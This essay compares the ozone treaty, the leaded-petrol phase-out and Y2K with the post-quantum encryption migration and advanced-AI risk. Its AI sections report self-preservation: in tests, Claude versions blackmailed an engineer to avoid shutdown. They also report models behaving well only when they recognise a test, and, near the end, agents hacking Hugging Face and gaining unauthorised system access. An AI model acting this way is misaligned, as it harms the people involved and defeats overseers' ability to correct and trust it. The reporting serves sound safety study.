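The ozone problem looked much harder in 1986 than it did in 1992, and the Montreal Protocol made much of the difference. DuPont had set aside its search for substitutes when it expected no regulation, and resumed it when it expected some. The treaty's trade limits made staying out a disadvantage instead of an advantage, and its fund brought in countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. The Kyoto Protocol had no incentives as strong. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall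 later, with a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by leaving. Canada did so without penalty after announcing its withdrawal in 2011.

The ozone hole was discovered at almost the same time as industry changed its position, so we cannot separate the two explanations using the history of CFCs. Other chemicals under the same treaty are a better test, because the same rules apply to them but some are harder to replace than others. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire suppressant that destroys ozone, because no effective alternative exists. American strawberry growers obtained exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide for more than a decade after its official phase-out in 2005. Good rules sped up the search for substitutes but did not guarantee its success.

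The Kigali Amendment shows that the same design can work on greenhouse gases when they come from a narrow industry. That design is harder to extend to fossil fuels. In 1993 the ozone treaty's members considered restricting goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, and decided this was not feasible. Almost everything in world trade takes energy to make, so a similar rule for carbon dioxide would have to cover nearly all traded goods.

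Governments can still change the incentives by paying for invention. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, after Germany and a few other countries had subsidised a market for them and Chinese factories had expanded to supply it. Limiting climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries, but the efforts of these few made cuts cheaper even for countries that had done nothing to bring the price down.

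### Leaded petrol

An easy fix was not enough to make leaded petrol disappear long before CFCs. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors researcher who later helped to develop the first CFC refrigerant, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but anyone could make it. General Motors and its partners could patent the lead additive, and they formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

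In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Several places banned it, and Ethyl suspended sales. A government committee then found no good grounds for prohibition but recommended further study, most of which the government left to the industry. For the next four decades Ethyl's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, was the leading authority on the subject. He argued that regulators should wait for proof of harm, but his own research was unlikely to provide it.

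The obstacle to banning leaded petrol lay within each country. A few companies earned a great deal from the additive, while the harm was spread across millions of children as slightly lower intelligence, which no parent could trace to leaded petrol. Free riding between countries can't explain the delay, because a country that banned lead kept most of the benefit.

The deadlock in the United States broke when carmakers came to benefit from unleaded petrol. To meet new limits on smog, they fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters. Lead destroys these converters, so carmakers needed petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. General Motors, which had helped to create the market for lead and had since sold its share of Ethyl, wanted lead removed from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by 37 per cent.

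That drop gave regulators the measurement they had lacked. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent within a year. It estimated that the benefits would be roughly three times the costs, and more than ten times if lead also raised adults' blood pressure. Refiners that cut lead early could make money by selling their unused allowance to those that needed more time. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996.

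No treaty set a date for the remaining countries to end leaded petrol. Manufacturers of the lead additive kept selling it wherever it was legal, and in 2010 the last large producer, Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia. Progress was quicker where governments did agree on a date. In 2001 representatives of African countries met in Dakar and agreed to end leaded petrol by 2005, and all of sub-Saharan Africa had done so by January 2006. It also helped that unleaded fuel was by then easy to import and that the UN and its partners supported the change. These governments did not need a new invention, and their own people had been breathing the lead for decades.

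Algeria used up its last stocks in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

DuPont made both the lead additive and CFCs, so a difference in corporate character is unlikely to explain why the two ended differently. When governments restricted CFCs, DuPont could sell its customers the replacement. The makers of the lead additive had no replacement to sell, because refiners could raise the quality of petrol by changing how they processed it.

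## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

The companies that make browsers, phones and cloud software can supply the replacement for today's encryption, much as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. They installed part of it before any law required them to. But they have no firm deadline, because the date of Q-Day, when a quantum computer can break today's encryption, is uncertain. Since December 2026 they have also had reason to doubt that today's encryption will last until Q-Day.

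### What a quantum computer would break

Key establishment lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on one over a line that anyone can tap. They then use that secret as a key to scramble their messages. A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached the real bank, or a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. Most systems do both jobs with RSA or elliptic curves, two older methods that depend on mathematical problems ordinary computers can't solve in any practical amount of time.

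In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that public-key encryption and digital signatures rely on. Whoever owned one could read other people's messages and forge their signatures. The ciphers that scramble the messages would stay secure if their keys were long enough, so organisations don't have to replace all their encryption.

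The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent nearly a decade evaluating replacements, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). In August 2024, NIST published the first three replacement standards: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

Future quantum computers put today's messages at risk, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now, including the exchange in which two computers agree on a key, and store it until a quantum computer can recover that key. New encryption protects only messages sent after a company installs it, so replacing it late leaves the recorded messages exposed. By contrast, a company that fixed the Year 2000 bug in its invoicing program in February 2000 could still reissue January's invoices.

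### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the planning problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. There is a problem if x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate, and expects the machine in 7. Since 10 + 5 = 15 is more than 7, it has a problem, and the size of the problem depends on when it sends each record:

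| Record sent | Must stay secret until | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | Year 7 | 0 |
| Today | Year 10 | 3 |
| In five years, just before migration ends | Year 15 | 8 |

If the hospital migrated in one year instead of five, the longest exposure would fall from eight years to four. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to finish three years ago (7 − 10 = −3), because its data must stay secret for ten years and the example assumes the encryption can be broken seven years from now. A shop that also takes five years to migrate, but whose messages need to stay secret for only one year, would have no exposure. Its last vulnerable messages would stop needing secrecy after six years (1 + 5 = 6), a year before the encryption can be broken.

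An organisation can work out x and y, but it has to guess z, and a single figure doesn't show how uncertain that guess is. If the machine has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier single-planner example, a five-year migration has a 41 per cent chance of finishing after the machine arrives, regardless of the data involved. The rule also treats migration as one event, although a hospital that moves its most sensitive records first can protect them well before year 5.

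### A smaller machine and earlier dates

Researchers measure the size of a quantum computer in qubits, its basic units. In 2012 they estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take about a billion qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and in 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would take fewer than half a million.

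These reductions came from better methods rather than new hardware. Quantum computers in 2025 had at most a few thousand qubits and made too many errors for such a long calculation. Engineers still have to close that gap, though it is smaller than they thought.

A quantum computer that takes a week to recover each key can recover about 50 a year, so its owner would presumably decrypt diplomatic cables rather than shopping orders. This slow pace would protect most people for a while, but not the organisations with the most valuable secrets.

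Deadlines for replacing encryption moved earlier as the estimates fell. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) links the lower estimates to decisions by Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, to aim for 2029. The US government then shortened its own deadline in June.

| Who set the date | What should change | By |
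|---|---|---|
| US national security memorandum, 2022 | As much of the government's quantum risk as feasible | 2035 |
| Google and Cloudflare, 2026 | Their own systems | 2029 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Key establishment on priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Signatures on priority systems | End of 2031 |
| US budget office, June 2026 | Remaining civilian government systems | 2035 |

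The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), defines priority systems as those that the government has designated as high-value or where a breach would have a high impact. It also calls for a rule that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure get help with planning but no deadline. The White House web page numbers the order 14409, but the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14412* (2026), numbers it 14412.

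The order excludes national security systems, which handle classified and military information, because the National Security Agency (NSA) sets their rules. Otto reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

The guide *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* points out that none of the June documents estimates when a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption will exist. Officials assumed that one would arrive and set deadlines based on how long replacing encryption takes and how much data adversaries may be recording, so they didn't need to agree on when it would arrive.

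### Why signatures come second

For most signatures, x in Mosca's rule is zero, because someone who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2035 can deceive customers from then on, but not those who checked it in 2026. Migration then only has to finish before the machine arrives. In the hospital's case it would, since migration takes 5 years and the machine arrives in 7.

The exception is equipment that can't change the key it trusts. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car next year with a permanent built-in key for checking software updates. If the car lasts 15 years and a quantum computer that can break the key arrives seven years from now, an attacker could install false updates for the car's last nine years. Owners of such equipment should treat replacing signatures as urgent.

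Signatures are also harder to replace. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve signatures common on the web. A browser opening a secure page typically receives five signatures and two public keys, which together would grow from about 450 bytes to about 14,700. The organisations that vouch for websites must also issue new certificates, and browser makers must add support for them.

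Partial progress also helps less with signatures than with key exchange. If half of all connections use ML-KEM, that half is safe from a later quantum computer. But while a browser still accepts the old signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge one even for a website that has a new certificate. Filippo Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), points out that signatures become secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Replacing them therefore requires a firm cut-off date for the old method as well as a date for introducing the new one.

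The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has adopted that standard. It will not count a system as quantum-resistant if only its key establishment has changed, and it considers the work finished only when owners have removed the old methods.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, and eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day.

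Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's replacement standards. Both companies had planned to migrate their systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

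No government agency has named the affected methods. Valsorda concluded from the NSA's guidance that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be this urgent only if quantum hardware had also advanced sharply, and officials mentioned no such advance. Officials haven't confirmed his inference. If he is right, z in Mosca's rule is the time until a large enough quantum computer or a practical version of the new attack exists, whichever comes first. Replacing signatures could no longer safely wait, since either would allow forgery.

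Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people not to ignore the warning, then softened this to advice to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Other experts urged calm, saying there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they still want businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised faster work on sensitive and critical systems and "a measured approach" for most others.

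*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who drew a similar distinction when he called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to something like the year 2000 repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. An organisation that rushes to replace its encryption can take down its own systems, as can happen with rushed software patches.

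Secrecy makes a calm response harder. Owners who don't know which method is weak can't repair the most exposed systems first, and have to rely on guesses from people who may or may not have inside information. But naming the method would show attackers where to look while most owners were still exposed. Project Zero's disclosure deadlines involve the same trade-off. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. But according to a Reuters report he cites, the NSA has already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants to see any future findings first.

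### Whether the replacement can be trusted

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published separate results about the replacement algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save space and time, their designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure. An Anthropic model found a new way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure.

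The new attack is faster only on very large versions of the problem. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes a million times n². When n is 20, the old method needs about a million steps and the new one needs 400 million. When n is 40, the old method needs about a trillion and the new one needs 1.6 billion.

A panel of outside cryptographers had about two weeks to review the results before they became public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation against today's standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but can't yet tell whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra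 structure, though these are less efficient.

The panel still recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources, and advised owners to choose the highest security level their systems can support. NIST remains confident in its standards and, Soghoian reports, plans to retire the old methods earlier than scheduled.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, researchers using another Anthropic model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still considering. No production system was at risk. Evaluations are meant to find such weaknesses, but HAWK also shows that a method can look sound for years and then lose much of its strength.

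Confidence in encryption comes mainly from failed attempts to break it. AI allows many more attempts a year, which could strengthen or destroy that confidence faster than before. The panel therefore asked AI companies to report failed attacks and the effort that went into them, as well as successful ones. The NSA's proposed restrictions could prevent such reports.

### How much has changed

Key establishment on the web has changed fastest. In early 2024, about 2 per cent of connections to Cloudflare used a post-quantum method. By late October 2025, more than half of the traffic from people, rather than automated programs, used one. By comparison, IPv6 took about 18 years to reach half of Google's users.

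Moving early is easier than it is with IPv6. A browser can offer both old and new key establishment methods in the same message, which adds about a thousand bytes, and the server picks the best one it supports. The browser's maker can therefore switch on the new method for all users without breaking their connections to servers that lack it. Google did this in Chrome in 2024, and Apple followed in its 2025 phone software.

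Traffic figures overstate how many websites have adopted post-quantum encryption, because a few companies carry so much of the web's traffic. When the security company F5 tested the million most popular websites in mid-2025, only 8.6 per cent supported post-quantum key establishment. The other sites may each have little traffic, but they include banks and clinics that hold confidential data.

Certificates are far behind key establishment in the move to post-quantum cryptography. In late 2025, browsers did not accept post-quantum certificates from public websites, so website owners had none to install. A year later, Valsorda still considered post-quantum signatures far less available than post-quantum key establishment.

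As with the 2038 fault, how hard a device is to fix depends on whether its software can be updated. Signal and Apple added post-quantum protection to their messaging apps in 2023 and 2024 through ordinary updates. Factory controllers, medical equipment and smart cards may need new hardware. The NSA has told owners to identify equipment they can't update, but nobody has a reliable count of it.

Government schedules suggest that most of the migration work is still ahead. US agencies had to submit their migration plans to the budget office by about 22 October 2026. They should run pilots in 2027 and 2028, then migrate most priority systems between 2028 and 2030. NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish a pilot on some of its own systems.

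Agencies first have to find the old encryption, which programmers have often built into other products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the lack of reliable inventories one of the greatest challenges. The executive order asks CISA and NIST to define, by around March 2027, a standard list of the cryptography inside each product. Similar lists of software components have proved hard to standardise and keep up to date.

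A shortage of approved products could also delay agencies that are otherwise ready. The government must validate the cryptographic modules that agencies use, which takes around 18 months or longer, so a supplier that wants its product ready by the end of 2030 has to submit it by mid-2029. CyberScoop's Johnson reported that in early 2026 NIST had only just tested its first post-quantum module and still had a backlog. The order directs NIST to speed up, but if the backlog remains, the government may have to grant exceptions or postpone the date.

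### Dates, tests and incentives

Government-imposed deadlines bind agencies and will probably bind their contractors. They may also affect other companies, because a contractor that must comply by 2030 will demand compliance from its own suppliers. Auditors and customers applied similar pressure over the Y2K bug. A hospital that sells nothing to the government faces much less pressure to comply.

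Owners can scan a system to see which encryption methods it uses, and test whether it still communicates with its partners after an upgrade. But they can't test whether ML-KEM, a replacement designed to resist quantum computers, would withstand one powerful enough to break today's encryption, because nobody has built one. Y2K teams could test their repairs before the deadline by setting clocks forward.

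A failure may also go unnoticed, because someone who decrypts a recorded message has no reason to announce it and the owner's systems keep working normally. Fix on failure was a sensible policy for many small firms before 2000, but it is a poor one when the owner can't detect the failure and repairing the system doesn't recover the secret.

Large technology companies have the strongest incentives to migrate, because they can protect millions of customers with one update and advertise the result. An organisation that holds other people's data has weaker incentives, because it pays for the migration now, while much of the harm from a breach would fall years later on its patients or customers. The White House estimated in 2024 that migration would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, excluding national security systems. Some of that pays for equipment they would have replaced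 anyway.

Everyone who uses the same encryption methods faces the same threat, so system owners can share tools and test results, as they did before 2000. They also depend heavily on one another, because a connection is secure only if both ends support the new method. The hardest condition to meet is that the repair should last, because attackers will keep trying to break the new encryption for as long as people use it.

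### Algorithms that owners can swap

No one knows when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, which is a reason to replace it now. But the replacements may have undiscovered weaknesses, which is a reason to wait for better ones. Engineers can ease this conflict by designing systems whose encryption algorithm can be changed without rebuilding everything around it, a property called crypto-agility. An owner can then install ML-KEM today and replace it if someone later finds a serious weakness.

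Past replacements of cryptographic methods were slow. In 2005 researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that browsers relied on when checking website certificates. The major browsers did not stop accepting certificates that used it until 2017.

Suppose a company has to install a new algorithm now, and for an extra $2 million it can design the system so that the next change costs $1 million instead of $10 million. The design saves $9 million if the company needs another change, so on average it is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 22 per cent (2 ÷ 9). If the design also shortens the next change from five years to six months, and each year of exposure costs $4 million, it saves another $18 million (4.5 × $4 million). It is then worthwhile when the chance of another change is above about 7 per cent (2 ÷ 27).

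A flexible design like this would have been worth less before 2000, because everyone knew the correct date and would not need to change it again. With encryption, even a small chance that the replacement will fail can justify the extra cost. The US budget office's June memo requires agencies to plan for such changes.

Replacing an encryption algorithm can't protect messages that someone recorded while the old one was in use. One response is to use a hybrid, which combines two methods so that an attacker must break both. If one method has a 30 per cent chance of failing during the time a message must stay secret, the other has a 5 per cent chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1.5 per cent. But many hybrids pair a new method with an old one. Once a quantum computer can break the old method, only the new one protects the message, and the risk in this example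 rises to 5 per cent.

The cryptographers' panel encourages hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics, while the budget office's memo calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". A hybrid protects against an unexpected break in one of its algorithms, but it gives engineers more to build, test and eventually remove. Flexible designs in general involve a similar tradeoff. A system that supports many algorithms has more code that could contain mistakes, and an attacker may be able to trick it into using the weakest algorithm it still accepts.

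A flexible system is also useful only if there is another trustworthy algorithm to switch to. The panel urged NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient. Civilian agencies can already use SLH-DSA, a signature method that does not depend on lattices. The NSA does not allow it in national security systems, where ML-DSA is the only approved general-purpose post-quantum signature.

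## Whether the conditions hold for advanced AI

People worried about advanced AI don't agree on what needs to be fixed, partly because they have different dangers in mind. Engineers who replace encryption know what the new algorithms have to do, even though they can't be sure the algorithms will last.

One risk is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue unintended goals and people can no longer stop or correct them. Another is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, such as by breaking into computers or designing weapons. The least dramatic is dependence. Banks, hospitals and power companies may build AI into their work until they can't easily manage without it, and then one faulty or unavailable system can disrupt many services.

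The conditions behind the year 2000 repairs apply to these risks very unevenly:

| Condition | Loss of control | Misuse | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Forecasts of when AI will be capable enough | None | None |
| Known fix | Partial, and only for current models | Partial, and attackers adapt | Yes, mostly backups and manual procedures |
| Test before the harm | Only in imitation settings | Partly, by hiring people to attack the safeguards | Yes, by switching the AI off |
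| Incentive to act | Strong for visible faults, weak for rare disasters | Mixed | Weak until a service fails |

### Forecasts as deadlines

Only loss of control has anything like a date, and that date is an estimate. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that defines its milestones by what a leading AI company would choose to do. An "automated coder" exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

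Daniel Kokotajlo expects these milestones sooner than his colleagues in the group do. His forecasts moved a long way within a year, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, record:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
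| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The last change came as a surprise. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

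In August, someone who adopted the end of 2028 as their deadline had about 28 months to prepare. If they moved the deadline to the end of 2027 in November, they had about 13 months left, so they lost 15 months of preparation time in three months. The US government also brought its encryption deadline forward, but agencies still had more than four years to prepare.

The forecasts could move back again. The November update relies heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's own methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised the figure to 75 per cent. By November they thought AI's effect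 on the speed of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. These are different measures, so both findings could be right, but a planner would infer very different deadlines from them.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Early in 2026 he expected it in three to five years, and by October he expected it in two to three, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), though other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimate. His co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Legg's view has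 changed much less, since he had named 2028 as a likely date more than a decade earlier.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress, including superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The widespread underestimation is a good reason to start preparing early, but 18 months of results don't show whether the next forecasts will be too slow or too fast.

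### Why capability and harm can have different dates

An unrepaired program could go wrong in 2000 simply because the date changed. The harm from an AI system that can do a researcher's job depends instead on what its developer lets it do and on whether people can correct it when it misbehaves.

Suppose two people both give a superhuman AI researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. One thinks such a system would have a 30 per cent chance of escaping human control, and the other thinks 0.3 per cent. Their estimates of a disaster by this route are 18 per cent and 0.18 per cent. A better forecast of when the system will arrive would do little to settle that disagreement.

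Uncertainty about AI risk will probably make cooperation harder. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could still cooperate when the loss was uncertain because they knew its average, but people disagree about the average loss from AI. They also don't know how much safety work would be enough, which is the kind of uncertainty that made the players' cooperation collapse.

Harm could also come before any of these milestones, since criminals can misuse models far less capable than AGI and hospitals can come to depend on them. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their safety standards.

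AI also differs from the year 2000 problem because its developers partly control the date. The November forecast assumes that they won't deliberately slow down much. Slowing down could give them more time for repairs, an option nobody had in 1999, but each developer can also bring the date forward by working faster.

### What alignment training can repair

Developers have made clear progress on alignment in current models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its model Claude. In one test, set in a fictional company, Claude read emails showing that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Some versions threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer left them running. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

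The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

They then tried training on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. These worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on imitations of the original test had raised the test score without a similar improvement elsewhere. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow helped too, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail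 rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these tests. But Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem". They ran most of their experiments on smaller models and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how its training measures success.

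Jack Lindsey, who works at the same company on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is less encouraging about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account from Kutasov's team, who also found that most of their early attempts fixed little beyond the test.

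Automation might make the repair cheaper, as it did for the year 2000 problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of tasks by itself, such as searching for papers and running experiments. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents with ideas from people did not improve their results.

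All ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could tell whether a change had helped. Chen and colleagues contrast this with work that people find hard to judge, such as supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. Similarly, the automated tools of the late 1990s made it easy to correct dates in program code, but people still had to check equipment and test whole systems. The alignment faults that agents can now repair are probably the easier part of the work.

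A fix for advanced AI could work before anyone can explain why, as the first vaccine did. But doctors gave that vaccine to people much like those already vaccinated, while AI developers need their methods to work on systems that do not exist yet.

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and limit who can use the most capable ones. Users who want to cause harm keep finding wording that gets past a refusal, so developers have to keep fixing the models. The remedies for dependence are much older. A hospital, for example, can keep enough trained staff to work without the AI, or arrange a second supplier. Both precautions cost money, but they make dependence the easiest of the three risks to fix.

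### Tests that resemble setting a clock forward

The owner of an AI-dependent service can run a test very close to a year 2000 test by switching the AI off for a day, as ARPANET's managers did with their old protocol in 1982. This shows which services stop, but it does not reveal plausible wrong answers like those the British hospital software gave pregnant women. To find these, the owner has to compare a sample of the AI's answers with people's answers, which is possible only while the owner still employs people who can do the work.

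No test for loss of control is quite as good as setting a computer's clock forward was for Y2K. A computer with its clock set to 2000 ran the same code, on the same date, as it would when 2000 arrived. Researchers who invent a blackmail scenario have to assume that the model would behave the same way in a real one, and the model they test is usually weaker than the ones that worry them most.

A perfect test score does not rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of cases still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it misbehaved at the same rate in real use, it would do so in about 30,000 of ten million tasks.

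A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves at 5 per cent of real opportunities, but recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in all of those. Researchers would see a rate of only 0.5 per cent. They might address this by making the model less aware that it is in a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how Lindsey's team did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal activity. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, it should behave worse after such a change.

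Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor what happens inside the models.

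Repeated use can also make a test less useful. If developers train a model on close imitations of the blackmail scenario, its score improves even if its behaviour elsewhere does not, and they lose a way of detecting the fault. Programmers could run a date test any number of times without making it less useful. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a good result for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

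### What developers gain from speed

Before 2000, a company director could be sued for doing too little about the Y2K bug but risked almost nothing by doing more than was needed. The incentives for the head of an AI company are closer to the opposite. Investors and staff can see the sales that go to rivals when a model is delayed, while the head of the company will probably be blamed for releasing it on time only if something goes badly wrong.

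Developers have commercial reasons to fix the faults that customers notice. A business won't give valuable work to an agent that deceives it or deletes its files, and a company known for reliable models can charge more. Liability for such harms can strengthen these incentives. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $2 billion in lost sales and remove a 30 per cent chance of $10 billion in damages. The testing avoids $3 billion in expected damages, so the developer delays the release.

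Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose the same three months of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the company is worth $100 billion. A court can't collect more than the company has, so the testing saves the company at most 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million in expected damages. It releases the model without the extra tests. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the tests would have been worth $50 billion to the world.

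The people who run the company could themselves suffer or die in the catastrophe, so they have more at stake than its share price. But this restrains them less if they expect a rival to release a similar model anyway. A manager who expects that may think the safest course is to stay ahead and be more careful than rivals would be.

The risk also depends heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). If four of them reduced their own risk to zero, the world would still face the fifth company's 2 per cent. But if one company found a method of alignment and published it, it could help all the others, provided they could use it.

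Companies that use AI have their own reason to neglect the risk of relying on the same supplier. Suppose each of ten banks has a fraud-checking system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the systems fail independently, all ten will practically never fail on the same day. If all the banks use the same model, they may all fail together about once every hundred days. Each bank's own risk is 1 per cent either way, so none has much reason to pay more for a different supplier, even though using different suppliers would make their customers collectively much safer.

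### Whether warnings change behaviour

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Tests for the Year 2000 bug also sometimes caused breakdowns, but the testers did not have to worry that the system would attack another company.

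Anthropic also reported that month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after a mistake in another organisation's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the testers wanted to measure what they could do.

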